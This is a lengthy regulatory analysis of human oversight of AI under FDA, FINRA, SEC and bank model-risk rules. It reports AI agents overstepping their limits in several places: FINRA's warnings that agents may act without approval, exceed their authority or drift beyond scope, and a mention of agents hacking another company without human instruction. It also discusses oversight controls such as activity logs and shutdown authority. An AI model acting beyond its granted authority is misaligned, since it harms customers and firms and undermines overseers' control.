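Better documentation would fix the first two faults. The third is harder to fix in a neural network, because its output depends on a vast number of numerical weights that individually have no clinical meaning. Developers can estimate which inputs mattered most, but the estimates can mislead. A language model can also write a fluent rationale that may not describe what produced its answer.

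However, a clinician may not need to know what happened inside the network. If a language model recommends a treatment for kidney failure and quotes the guideline and the laboratory results that make the patient eligible, the doctor can check the recommendation against them. One of the FDA's examples of software that meets its criteria, a program that matches kidney patients to practice guidelines, relies on this kind of evidence. The doctor could not check a recommendation this way if the model had based it on correlations it found in 100,000 records, because there would be no guideline to quote.

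Criterion 4 favors AI that bases its recommendations on published evidence over AI that finds new patterns, even when the second kind is more accurate. This is defensible because the maker of the more accurate model can still sell it after proving its performance to the FDA.

### Urgent decisions

According to the guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails Criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. The FDA also says urgency increases *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary entries in the medical record.

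Small changes in purpose can move a product across this line. The FDA will not enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, the agency intends to regulate it as a device. Similarly, the FDA will not enforce the rules against software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but it intends to regulate such software if the pain follows an injury.

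The statute doesn't mention urgency, which leaves the FDA's reading open to challenge after *Loper Bright*. The agency has a good argument about a sepsis alarm, which is useful only if staff act on it quickly. Its argument is weaker where a professional can check urgent advice in seconds, as when a nurse need only look at a patient's allergy list to confirm a drug allergy warning. The FDA accepts that such warnings can qualify for the exemption.

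### How a regulated model can change

Companies sometimes try to avoid device review by understating what a product does. In February 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter, *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), to the Denver maker of an AI screening app. Exer had listed the app as exercise-measuring equipment, which is exempt from 510(k) review. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) reports that the FDA alleged Exer marketed it to screen for, diagnose and treat muscle, bone and nerve disorders. SeniorLife Technologies received a similar letter later that year over an app it promoted for "pre-diagnosing" conditions including Alzheimer's disease.

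The FDA authorizes a particular version of a device, so a significant change normally requires a new filing. This suits a hip implant better than a model that developers want to retrain every few months. Section 515C of the same act, which Congress added in 2022, therefore allows a *predetermined change control plan*. The company describes future changes, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

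Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the changes the company intends to make; the methods for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

Suppose the FDA clears a sepsis alarm that catches 85% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients who don't have sepsis. The plan allows the company to retrain the model on new records from hospitals that use it. Before releasing a new version, the company must test it on records kept out of training and show that it does at least as well on both measures. The impact assessment covers what could go wrong, such as a version that works worse for older patients.

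A retrained version that catches 88% of cases with 9% false alarms meets the plan, so the company can release it without another filing. A version that catches 92% with 13% false alarms does not meet the plan, so the company would need a new submission to release it, even though some hospitals might prefer it. Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the company must carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies, and must file a new submission for any change that is outside the plan or misses its acceptance criteria. Extending the alarm from adults to children would also need a new submission, unless the plan had listed it.

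FDA staff thus approve the limits once, and the company tests whether each version stays within them. No clinician has to approve an update. Hospitals still need to know which version they are running, especially when they investigate a case the alarm missed. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA added a section on version control when it finalized the guidance in December 2024.

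### The quality unit's decision

In drug manufacturing, a human must approve the product however well the software performs. The *current good manufacturing practice* (CGMP) rules set minimum standards for making, testing and storing drugs. Under 21 CFR 211.22 (*Responsibilities of quality control unit*, eCFR), every manufacturer must have a quality unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, in-process materials and finished drugs. The unit must also approve or reject procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

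In a hypothetical batch of cough syrup, the quality unit approves the ingredients before production staff use them. Software then controls the mixing and records weights, temperatures and times. The plant bottles 94% of the expected amount, although its own limits are 97% to 101%. The eCFR's *Production record review* requires the firm to thoroughly investigate an unexplained discrepancy of this kind. It also requires the quality unit to review and approve all production records before the firm releases a batch.

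An AI agent could do much of this work, such as comparing every entry with its limit, tracing the shortfall to syrup left in a pipe and drafting the investigation report. Someone in the quality unit must still decide whether the explanation is right and whether the bottled syrup is safe to sell. If that person signs electronically, 21 CFR Part 11 governs the signature and its audit trail.

The rules are much more relaxed about automating production steps. For some tasks, such as weighing ingredients and calculating yields, they call for one person to do the work and another to check it. Under 21 CFR 211.68(c), automated equipment can do the work if one person checks that it did so properly. In *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing*, a policy guide for its staff, the FDA accepts that a computer may give the same or greater assurance that a step was done correctly.

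The quality unit's role is different because the unit is responsible for the product. The regulations define it as a person or part of an organization that the firm designates, and software is neither. The unit also needs the authority to stop a shipment that the production manager wants to send. Software can block a release, but someone in the firm can change its settings.

Medicare lets software approve care but not deny it, because a wrongful denial harms the patient. In drug production, a wrongful approval is more dangerous because it can send a contaminated medicine to thousands of people, while a wrongful rejection mainly costs the manufacturer money. The rule still gives the quality unit authority over both approvals and rejections. A drug maker might reasonably let software put a suspicious batch on hold at once and leave the final rejection to the unit.

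Even in a routine batch, a reviewer who knows the plant may be aware of problems that left no trace in the record, which software that checks the record cannot find. The argument against compulsory human review is strongest for these batches, because a reviewer adds little by rereading the same numbers if every measurement is within its limits and the software has proved better than people at finding errors.

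### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated April 2, gives the clearest account of how the agency applies these rules to AI. A warning letter is a formal notice of significant violations. It is not a penalty, but if the firm doesn't correct the problems, the agency can seize products or seek a court order.

Purolea, a company in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labeled for shingles and genital herpes. When FDA investigators visited in October 2025, the company told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had created its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production records, which set out how to make each product.

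The FDA objected that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, not that it had used AI to write them. The lack of review violated the quality unit's duty under 211.22(c) to approve or reject procedures and specifications. Investigators also found that Purolea had sold drugs without *process validation*, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. According to the letter, the company replied that it did not know of the requirement because its AI agent "never told you it was required".

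Purolea had already stopped making drugs, but the FDA wrote that if it resumes and uses AI for CGMP work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Read literally, that would cover even routine suggestions, such as reordering gloves. The letter addresses one firm with serious failings and creates no general rule, so other manufacturers should probably read the sentence in light of the examples it gives, which are procedures and specifications. They would still be unwise to ignore it, because it shows how the FDA interprets 211.22 when an AI agent drafts such documents.

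DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in its CGMP duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that the earlier ones concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device.

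Purolea would almost certainly have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant. The company had not tested finished products for harmful microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), a keyword search by a compliance software vendor, found five FDA letters and inspection reports up to April 2026 that mentioned AI. In all five, the FDA also cited more serious and better-established violations.

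We therefore learn little from the case about how the FDA would treat a competent manufacturer whose staff approve AI drafts after a quick look. We do learn that a human reviewer needs enough knowledge to disagree with the AI. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), said that nobody at the company seemed to know enough to recognize that the AI was wrong. A signature from such a person would have been no more acceptable to the FDA than having no review. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted by NutraIngredients, suggests as a practical test that staff should be able to defend what a quality document contains and why.

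### Ability to check and duty to sign

Criterion 4 applies to the company that makes the software, mostly while it designs the product. The quality unit's duty applies to the company that uses the software, and the unit must carry it out for every batch and every new procedure. A program keeps its exemption even if a doctor follows its advice without opening any of the studies behind it. A quality manager who signs a batch record without reading it does break the rule, and an FDA investigator can use the signature to identify whom to question.

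Improvements in AI also affect medical software and drug production differently. If a medical model is too opaque or too fast for clinicians to check, its maker can prove to the FDA that it works, and the agency's review then replaces the clinician's check. A drug maker, however, could not replace its quality unit even with software that had never missed a defect, unless the FDA changed the regulation. Requiring the quality unit is easier to justify for new procedures and specifications, where one mistake can spoil every later batch, than for routine batches of a drug the company has made many times.

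Drug makers can still borrow from the device test by requiring an AI agent to link each step of a draft procedure to the regulation and test data behind it. The quality unit could then check those sources before it signs. Such links help a reviewer catch false statements, but they would not have helped Purolea, whose agent left out a requirement. To catch omissions, a reviewer needs a list of requirements from a source other than the agent.

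## Supervision of AI by registered staff in brokerage firms

FINRA requires brokerage firms to approve only a few things in advance, mainly advertising, whereas a drug maker's quality unit must approve every batch before it ships. Firms can check much of the rest by sample, because a large firm's brokers may send tens of thousands of emails and orders a week, too many to approve one by one. Both the approvals and the checks are the job of a *registered principal*, a licensed supervisor whom FINRA can fine, suspend or bar.

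### Rule 3110, step by step

Suppose a firm with 200 brokers wants to give them an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires the firm to have a system for supervising its *associated persons* (roughly, the people who run it or do its securities business). The system must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules, and the firm keeps final responsibility for it.

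A firm's written procedures must cover each type of business it does and the people who do it. The firm must amend them promptly when its supervisory system changes, so if it starts screening emails with software, it has to add that to the procedures. It must also enforce the procedures, and a firm that ignores them breaks the rule even if they are excellent.

The firm must also designate a principal with the authority to supervise each type of business, and assign each registered broker to a particular supervisor. It must keep a record of who these supervisors were, and when they served, for at least three years. Supervisors may not oversee their own activities or have their pay set by anyone they oversee, although very small firms can document why they cannot comply.

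A principal must review all of the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. However, the firm does not have to examine each trade in detail if it has a risk-based system that directs the principal to the areas with the most violations and the greatest risks.

The firm must also review emails to identify complaints, customers' instructions, matters involving customers' money or securities, and subjects that other rules specify. It decides how much review its business needs for the remaining emails. If it lets some go out unchecked, it must train its staff, document the training and follow up. The record of a review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action on a significant problem. The rule states, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The Medicare regulations are less specific about what a clinician must do with a file.

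The words "reasonably designed" set a standard for the supervisory system, not for each result. FINRA's predecessor explained in 1999 that no system can guarantee compliance, but a firm's system must reflect sound thinking about its own business. A firm does not necessarily break Rule 3110 when a broker lies to a customer, but it can break the rule before any customer loses money. One misstated bond interest rate from the AI assistant does not alone prove a violation, but a firm would be much harder to defend if it had never tested whether the assistant makes up interest rates.

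### When a principal must approve first

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written messages by audience. A *retail communication* reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and a principal must approve it before the firm uses it. *Correspondence* reaches 25 or fewer, and the firm supervises it under Rule 3110. For messages that go only to institutions, such as pension funds, the firm writes its own review procedures.

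Suppose the assistant drafts an email recommending a bond fund. If a broker sends it to 10 customers, the firm may be able to review it after it is sent, or review only a sample of such emails. If the broker sends it to 30 customers within a month, a principal must approve it first, and the firm must keep a record of the principal's name and the approval date. Posts in interactive online forums are exempt from advance approval, as are messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. Messages to any audience must be fair and balanced and, with few exceptions, may not predict performance.

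AI makes this sorting difficult because a program can write 5,000 customers their own versions of the same sales pitch. The mailing is a retail communication if the versions count as one pitch, but if they count separately, each is correspondence, which no principal has to see in advance. Treating them as one pitch fits the purpose of the rule better, since a single mistake could reach all 5,000 people, but the text doesn't specify how different two messages must be to count separately.

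FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposed dropping the requirement that a principal approve each retail communication before use, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Firms would decide which categories of communication need advance approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity and the preparer's qualifications. They would have to train staff and monitor the communications they send, and the content standards would stay the same. Mayer Brown (2026) ranks the proposal among the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernize the supervision of brokers' communications. Comments closed on September 11, and the existing requirement continues unless the SEC approves a change.

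The notice also contains evidence about how well advance approval works. Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before filing. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff found that 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use broke the rules, as did 24% of the 4,501 filed before use. Among first-year filings from new firms, the figure was 69%. Principals had therefore approved more than 17,000 faulty communications. That is a poor record, but it leaves out the bad drafts that principals stopped, so it can't show how much investors would lose if the requirement were removed. The results for new firms suggest that approval does little when the approver is inexperienced. FINRA would still require those firms to file in advance for a year, starting from a firm's first filing so that firms can't use up the year by waiting to file.

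### What FINRA asks of firms that use generative AI

FINRA has no separate rule for generative AI. It reminded firms in *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) that its existing rules apply to the technology as they would to any other tool. A firm that uses generative AI to supervise, for instance to review emails, "should address" in its procedures how it manages the risk of model errors, how it protects data, and whether the model is reliable and accurate. It should also evaluate a tool before deploying it. This covers vendors' tools too, including AI features embedded in products the firm already has, which can arrive through a routine software update.

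The notice created no new requirements. Debevoise's *FINRA Issues Brief Reminder on Managing Generative AI Risk in Supervisory Tools* (2024) contrasts FINRA's approach of surveys, white papers and reminders with the SEC's early attempt to write new rules.

FINRA (2025) used milder language on the same point in its annual oversight report for 2026, where it said that the procedures of a firm that relies on generative AI for supervision "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. It was more specific about monitoring, and suggested that firms store logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias.

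These records are most useful together. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told her a fund could not lose money. The log shows her question and the assistant's answer. The version record shows whether the firm has since replaced that model and which other customers used it. If reviewers had checked a sample of answers every week, they might have found the problem before she complained.

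FINRA introduced all of this as something firms "may want to consider" and stated that the report creates no new legal requirements. Some of the same records may be required anyway under SEC Rule 17a-4, which governs how long brokers keep their communications. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) interprets the report as expecting firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures as their use of technology changes. Rule 3110, which is binding, supports that expectation by requiring the procedures to keep up with the firm's supervisory system.

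### AI agents in the 2026 and 2027 reports

FINRA's 2026 oversight report was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or mishandle sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge needed for securities work, and one with badly designed rewards may pursue results that hurt investors. When an agent works through many steps, the way it reached an outcome can also be hard to trace. FINRA left firms to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions, rather than prescribing controls.

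In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, listed six types of AI agent that firms had begun to explore: those that converse with people, write software, detect fraud, watch for suspicious trading, automate office processes, and execute trades. He observed that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. A new broker asked to "tidy up" a client's portfolio knows without being told not to sell everything in it. A supervisor has to give an agent that instruction explicitly or block the sale.

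FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The true share is probably higher, since employees may use tools their firm doesn't know about. FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound errors they have made up, and that "limited auditability" can make these risks worse. This time it suggested specific safeguards:

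- narrow access to the firm's systems
- no reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems
- detailed activity logs
- clear authority to shut an agent down

The second safeguard, which would keep agents from trading, moving money or altering accounts, would change the most. An agent could still read, search, compare and draft, and its mistakes would reach a customer only if a person passed them on or the firm let it send messages itself. But the safeguard also excludes trade execution, one of the six uses Ruppert had described eleven months earlier. The list isn't binding, so a firm can still use an agent that executes trades, but it should expect to explain what it has done instead to control the risk. Part of its answer will be the SEC's Market Access Rule, which already requires brokers to set limits on the orders they send to a market.

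### Duties and suggestions

| Measure | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures that fit the business and keep up with changes in supervision | Rule 3110 | Duty |
| A named principal for each type of business | Rule 3110 | Duty |
| Principal's review of transactions and correspondence, with written evidence | Rule 3110 | Duty, but the firm may review by risk |
| Principal's approval of retail communications before use | Rule 2210 | Duty, with exceptions; FINRA has proposed to relax it |
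| Procedures that address model risk, data and accuracy when AI supervises | Notice 24-09 | Guidance on how to meet Rule 3110 |
| Prompt and output logs, model-version tracking, human review of outputs | 2026 report | Suggestion |
| Narrow access, no reach into trading, payment or account changes, activity logs, shutdown authority | 2027 report | Suggestion |

A suggestion can become binding in practice. If a firm's written procedures say it will log every prompt, Rule 3110 requires the firm to enforce that procedure, and FINRA can discipline it for failing to. A careful firm will therefore adopt only the controls it can maintain. After an accident, FINRA could also argue that a system without logs or an off switch was not reasonably designed, but it would have to prove this from the firm's circumstances and could not rely on its own report alone.

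Supervision rules matter more with AI agents because fraud is harder to prove. Securities fraud usually requires *scienter* (intent or recklessness). After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026 without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Rule 3110 partly answers this for brokerage firms, because FINRA has to show only that the firm's supervision fell short, not that anyone meant harm.

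### Whether software may do the supervising

Firms have long used software to search emails for suspicious words such as "guarantee". A language model can also recognize a promise of safe returns that uses none of the listed words. It can read every message, while a principal with a few hours a week reads very few. Rule 3110 leaves room for this by permitting risk-based review and letting a principal delegate parts of email review to people who need not be registered. FINRA now accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed system for reviewing communications if the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

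The argument against letting software do the whole job also starts from the rule text. A registered principal must conduct the reviews, the permission to delegate refers to "persons", and the principal remains ultimately responsible for delegated work. Rule 2210 likewise requires approval by a principal, and software cannot be one. The licensing requirement also has a practical purpose, because a principal who could lose their career for approving a misleading advertisement has a personal reason to resist a sales manager who wants it published quickly.

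In 2021, FINRA found that Robinhood, a brokerage app, had relied on "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by principals, to decide which customers could trade options. The bots often acted on inconsistent or illogical information and approved thousands of customers who did not qualify or whose accounts showed warning signs. Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million over this and other failings, without admitting or denying the findings. The bots were simple programs, and a current model would probably flag a 20-year-old who claimed decades of trading experience. Even with better software, the firm would have needed someone to notice when approvals went wrong.

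Under the current rules, software may read, sort and recommend, but a principal has to be able to know how well it does so. Suppose the 200 brokers send 20,000 emails a week and the software flags 300. A principal who reads only those 300 can identify false alarms but can't tell how many emails the software missed. If the principal also reads 200 emails drawn at random from the other 19,700 and finds two that should have been flagged, the software probably missed about 200 that week. Because the sample is small, the real number could be anywhere from about 25 to 700, but the firm can use even that rough estimate to decide whether to retune the software. Rule 3110 does not expressly require a random sample, but it is hard to see how a principal could vouch for the software without one.

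Firms should also be wary of using the same model to write and review messages. The ban on supervising one's own activities applies only to people, but the reasoning behind it also applies to models, because a model that makes a factual error when writing an email may well miss that error when reviewing it.

FINRA may soon hear from firms how far they have gone, since it asked in its July notice how they use AI to "generate, supervise, review or approve" communications. Some commenters had already told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval does not fit with extensive use of AI to review and approve messages. The proposal would resolve much of that conflict for low-risk messages, since no principal would have to approve them individually, but it would still require procedures for review by a qualified principal.

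### Whether an agent that recommends investments needs a license

People who recommend securities to a brokerage firm's customers must generally register with FINRA and pass exams. An AI agent that asks a customer about her savings, suggests a fund and takes her order does what a registered representative does. If an unregistered employee did the same, the firm would be breaking the rules.

One argument for reserving such work for registered people is that registration protects customers. Exams test for minimum competence, the public can look up a broker's disciplinary history, and FINRA can bar a bad broker from the industry. If a firm could replace all its representatives with an AI agent, its customers would lose these protections even though no regulator had decided that they should.

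The opposing argument is that an AI agent cannot register, and so breaks no rule by failing to, because FINRA's by-laws define associated persons as natural persons for registration purposes. The firm is still liable for what the agent recommends. Regulation Best Interest, the SEC rule that requires brokers to put a retail customer's interests ahead of their own, binds the firm as well as its staff. The SEC's record-keeping rule for such recommendations requires firms to record the identity of the associated person, "if any", responsible for the account, which suggests that the SEC expected some accounts to have none.

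The definitions seem to favor the second view, but the agent is still subject to supervision. Rule 3110 requires procedures for each type of business and a review of all transactions, whether a person or an agent proposed them. However, the definitions leave a gap because they include no test of the agent's competence. FINRA closed a similar gap for trading algorithms in 2017 by requiring the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying certain trading strategies to register as securities traders. It could also require registration for people who design agents that make recommendations, which would give it a qualified person to question without requiring one in every conversation.

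Until FINRA or the SEC settles the matter, a cautious firm would have a registered representative approve each recommendation before the customer sees it. This review costs more relative to the amount invested when a customer invests $20 a week than when she moves her retirement savings, so firms with many small accounts have the most to gain from an answer. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that House Democrats asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins in June 2026 for the agency's view of brokerage and advice through AI agents. Their concerns included agentic trading on retail platforms, where a customer's own agent may place the orders.

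### Investment advisers and SEC examinations

The SEC or state regulators, not FINRA, oversee investment advisers, who charge for advice or for managing money. "Robo-advisers" have recommended portfolios by algorithm for more than a decade, and the SEC has regulated them by holding the firm responsible. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser owes its clients a *fiduciary duty*, meaning it must give advice in their best interest and fully disclose its conflicts. SEC rules also require a registered adviser to have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. They do not require a registered principal, so an adviser has more freedom than a broker to choose who oversees its AI.

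The SEC has no AI rule for advisers. In 2023 it proposed one on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Advisers can still be penalized for neglecting their general duties. In January 2025 the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties after the SEC found that the firm had known about weaknesses in its investment models for years without fixing them. One employee had made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, and the SEC charged the firm with failing to supervise him. The case would have turned out much the same if the models had been simple spreadsheets, because the fault was that an employee could change the models without permission.

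Advisers seem worried about AI but slow to decide who should check it. In a 2026 industry survey, 85% of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points from 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*). Few firms have clear policies on human oversight (Shaw, 2026, *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*). Misra (2026), in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face*, argues that adding human oversight to AI outputs is often the answer. Such oversight is usually a way for an adviser to meet its fiduciary duty, not a separate legal requirement, and it helps only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to disagree with the AI.

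Each year the SEC publishes its examination priorities, which show where examiners will look but create no duties. The 2026 priorities included whether firms describe their AI accurately and have adequate policies for monitoring and supervising it. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will look at advisers' fee conflicts, complex products and threats from "super intelligence" in 2027. Brokers face new reviews of their compliance with Regulation Best Interest and anti-money-laundering rules. A broker whose AI agent recommends investments could therefore have to defend those recommendations to SEC examiners in 2027, before anyone has settled whether the agent's work requires a license.

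## Independent testing and examination of models in banks and insurers

A brokerage principal can see what is wrong with a misleading email by reading it, but a bank employee who reviews a single refused car loan often can't see a fault in the bank's scoring model, because the fault may show up only across thousands of loans. Bank regulators therefore pay close attention to the model, including who tested it, what they found and whether the bank acted on the findings. Insurance regulators do the same, but they look mainly for unfair treatment of customers, while bank regulators look mainly for financial loss.

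### What counts as a model

The main text for banks is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued together on April 17. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition therefore covers a program that estimates an applicant's chance of default. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as a program that rejects every applicant under 18.

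*Model risk* is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. It depends on the model's complexity, assumptions and data, and on how much the bank relies on the model and for what. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a model that hardly affects its business. A good model can also be risky if a bank misuses it, for example by applying a score built for car loans to small businesses.

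### Validating a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model for car loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that they will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. The bank refuses anyone above 8%. Before launch, the developers test the model on loans that were not used to train it, including some from a later period.

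*Validation* is a further check on whether a model performs as expected and where it stops being reliable. It normally comes before first use. The guidance accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, but suggests that the bank warn users of the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the agencies kept the three traditional components of validation from their earlier guidance.

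Validators assess *conceptual soundness* by examining the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. In this case, they might notice that the bank has repayment records only for people it approved, so the model has learned little about the kinds of applicants the bank used to refuse. When a model is too complex to assess from theory alone, the guidance allows other evidence, such as comparisons with other models or measures of how much each input affects the output.

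In *outcomes analysis*, validators compare predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank expected about 200 defaults, but 300 occurred. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 14, and 100 extra defaults would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But a recession can make many borrowers default at once, so the validators have to work out whether the model was faulty or the economy changed. If the model still ranks borrowers in the right order, the bank may only need to adjust its estimates upward. If not, it probably needs a new model.

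*Ongoing monitoring* means continuing these comparisons after launch and checking for changes in products, customers, data and markets. The bank would have to wait two years for complete results, so it would also look for early signs such as missed first payments. If it began lending through a ride-hailing company, whose drivers' incomes vary from month to month, the model could fail for those borrowers even though nobody had changed it.

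Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about many individuals. If a bank refuses 1,000 people who each have a 9% chance of default, about 910 of them would have repaid. Validation cannot identify those 910, but credit law gives each of them a right to the reasons for the refusal.

### Effective challenge

Under the guidance, models should get *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Suppose a validator finds that the car-loan model was trained only on data from years of low unemployment, and recommends limiting how many loans the bank makes using it. The validator needs enough expertise to spot the problem and enough independence to report it, which is doubtful if their bonus depends on loan volume. They also need enough standing that the head of car lending can't ignore them.

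A bank decides how much authority its model validators have. FINRA licenses registered principals, and FDA rules give a drug maker's quality unit the authority to reject a batch, but no comparable rule lets a validator veto a credit model. A chief executive who overrules the validator and launches the model does not break the law by doing that alone.

The agencies' 2011 guidance said that validators should generally be people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk management. This is reasonable, since a separate department can approve every model it reviews. The change gives banks more freedom but makes examiners' work harder, because judging the rigor of a review takes more time and statistical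 knowledge than checking an organization chart.

AI can do much of the work of validation, such as running thousands of tests on unusual combinations of income and debt. It could not provide effective challenge alone, because the guidance describes that as done by "individuals" with influence in the organization. A person still has to take the results to the head of car lending, for example, and insist on a change.

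### Inventories, documents and vendors

Banks commonly keep a *model inventory*, a list of the models they use or are developing. An entry for a car-loan model might give its owner, purpose, data sources, known limitations and last validation date. The list also helps a bank find risks that its models share. If the car-loan model, the credit-card model and the model that sets the bank's reserves all use the same unemployment forecast, an error in the forecast will affect all three.

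The 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. SR 26-2 sets no such test, but says that adequate documentation can help a bank track validators' recommendations, fix faulty models and keep operating when staff leave.

Banks often buy models whose code and data the vendor keeps secret. Under the guidance, a bank should still understand a vendor's model, including its design, development data and performance, and have someone validate it. The bank can do part of this without the code by scoring its own past borrowers with the model and comparing the scores with who repaid. This test doesn't show why the model works or when it might stop working.

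### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the earlier guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few people at the banks had challenged those models.

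SR 11-7 also applied to a wider range of tools than SR 26-2, because its definition of a model did not include the word "complex". It called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing of validation depends on the model and how often it changes. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app might be one example.

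The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew several older documents, including the model-risk booklet in the agency's handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. The 1997 bulletin's appendix covered both financial soundness and legal compliance. SR 26-2 still covers the car-loan model, but OCC examiners no longer have the bulletin written specifically for credit-scoring models.

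#### Guidance that examiners cannot enforce

SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

So an examiner should not criticize the bank just because its inventory omits the car-loan model. If the bank lent heavily based on the model's estimates, ignored two years of excess defaults and lost a large part of its capital, the examiner could object to the lending. The missing inventory entry would not be the violation, though it might help explain the loss.

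#### Footnote 3

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (footnote 3). It still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. For anything excluded, the footnote says that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls.

The footnote doesn't define "generative" or "agentic", so it's hard to tell which parts of a system that combines several tools are in scope. If an AI agent collects an applicant's documents, sends the figures to the car-loan model and acts on the score, SR 26-2 still covers the scoring model but not the agent. A bank could validate the score carefully and find nothing in SR 26-2 about an agent that enters annual income as monthly income.

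The exclusion also means that if the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads bank statements and estimates the chance of default, the guidance no longer covers the system. This is odd, because the new system does the same job and is harder to test. The switch gives the bank little legal protection, since the laws on lending and safe banking still apply.

### What still binds a bank that uses agents

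Consumer protection, anti-money-laundering and privacy laws apply to a bank's activities whatever software it uses. Bank regulators also have a general power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. If an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices sent $40 million to a fraudster because nobody had capped its payments, the OCC could act over the missing cap without citing SR 26-2.

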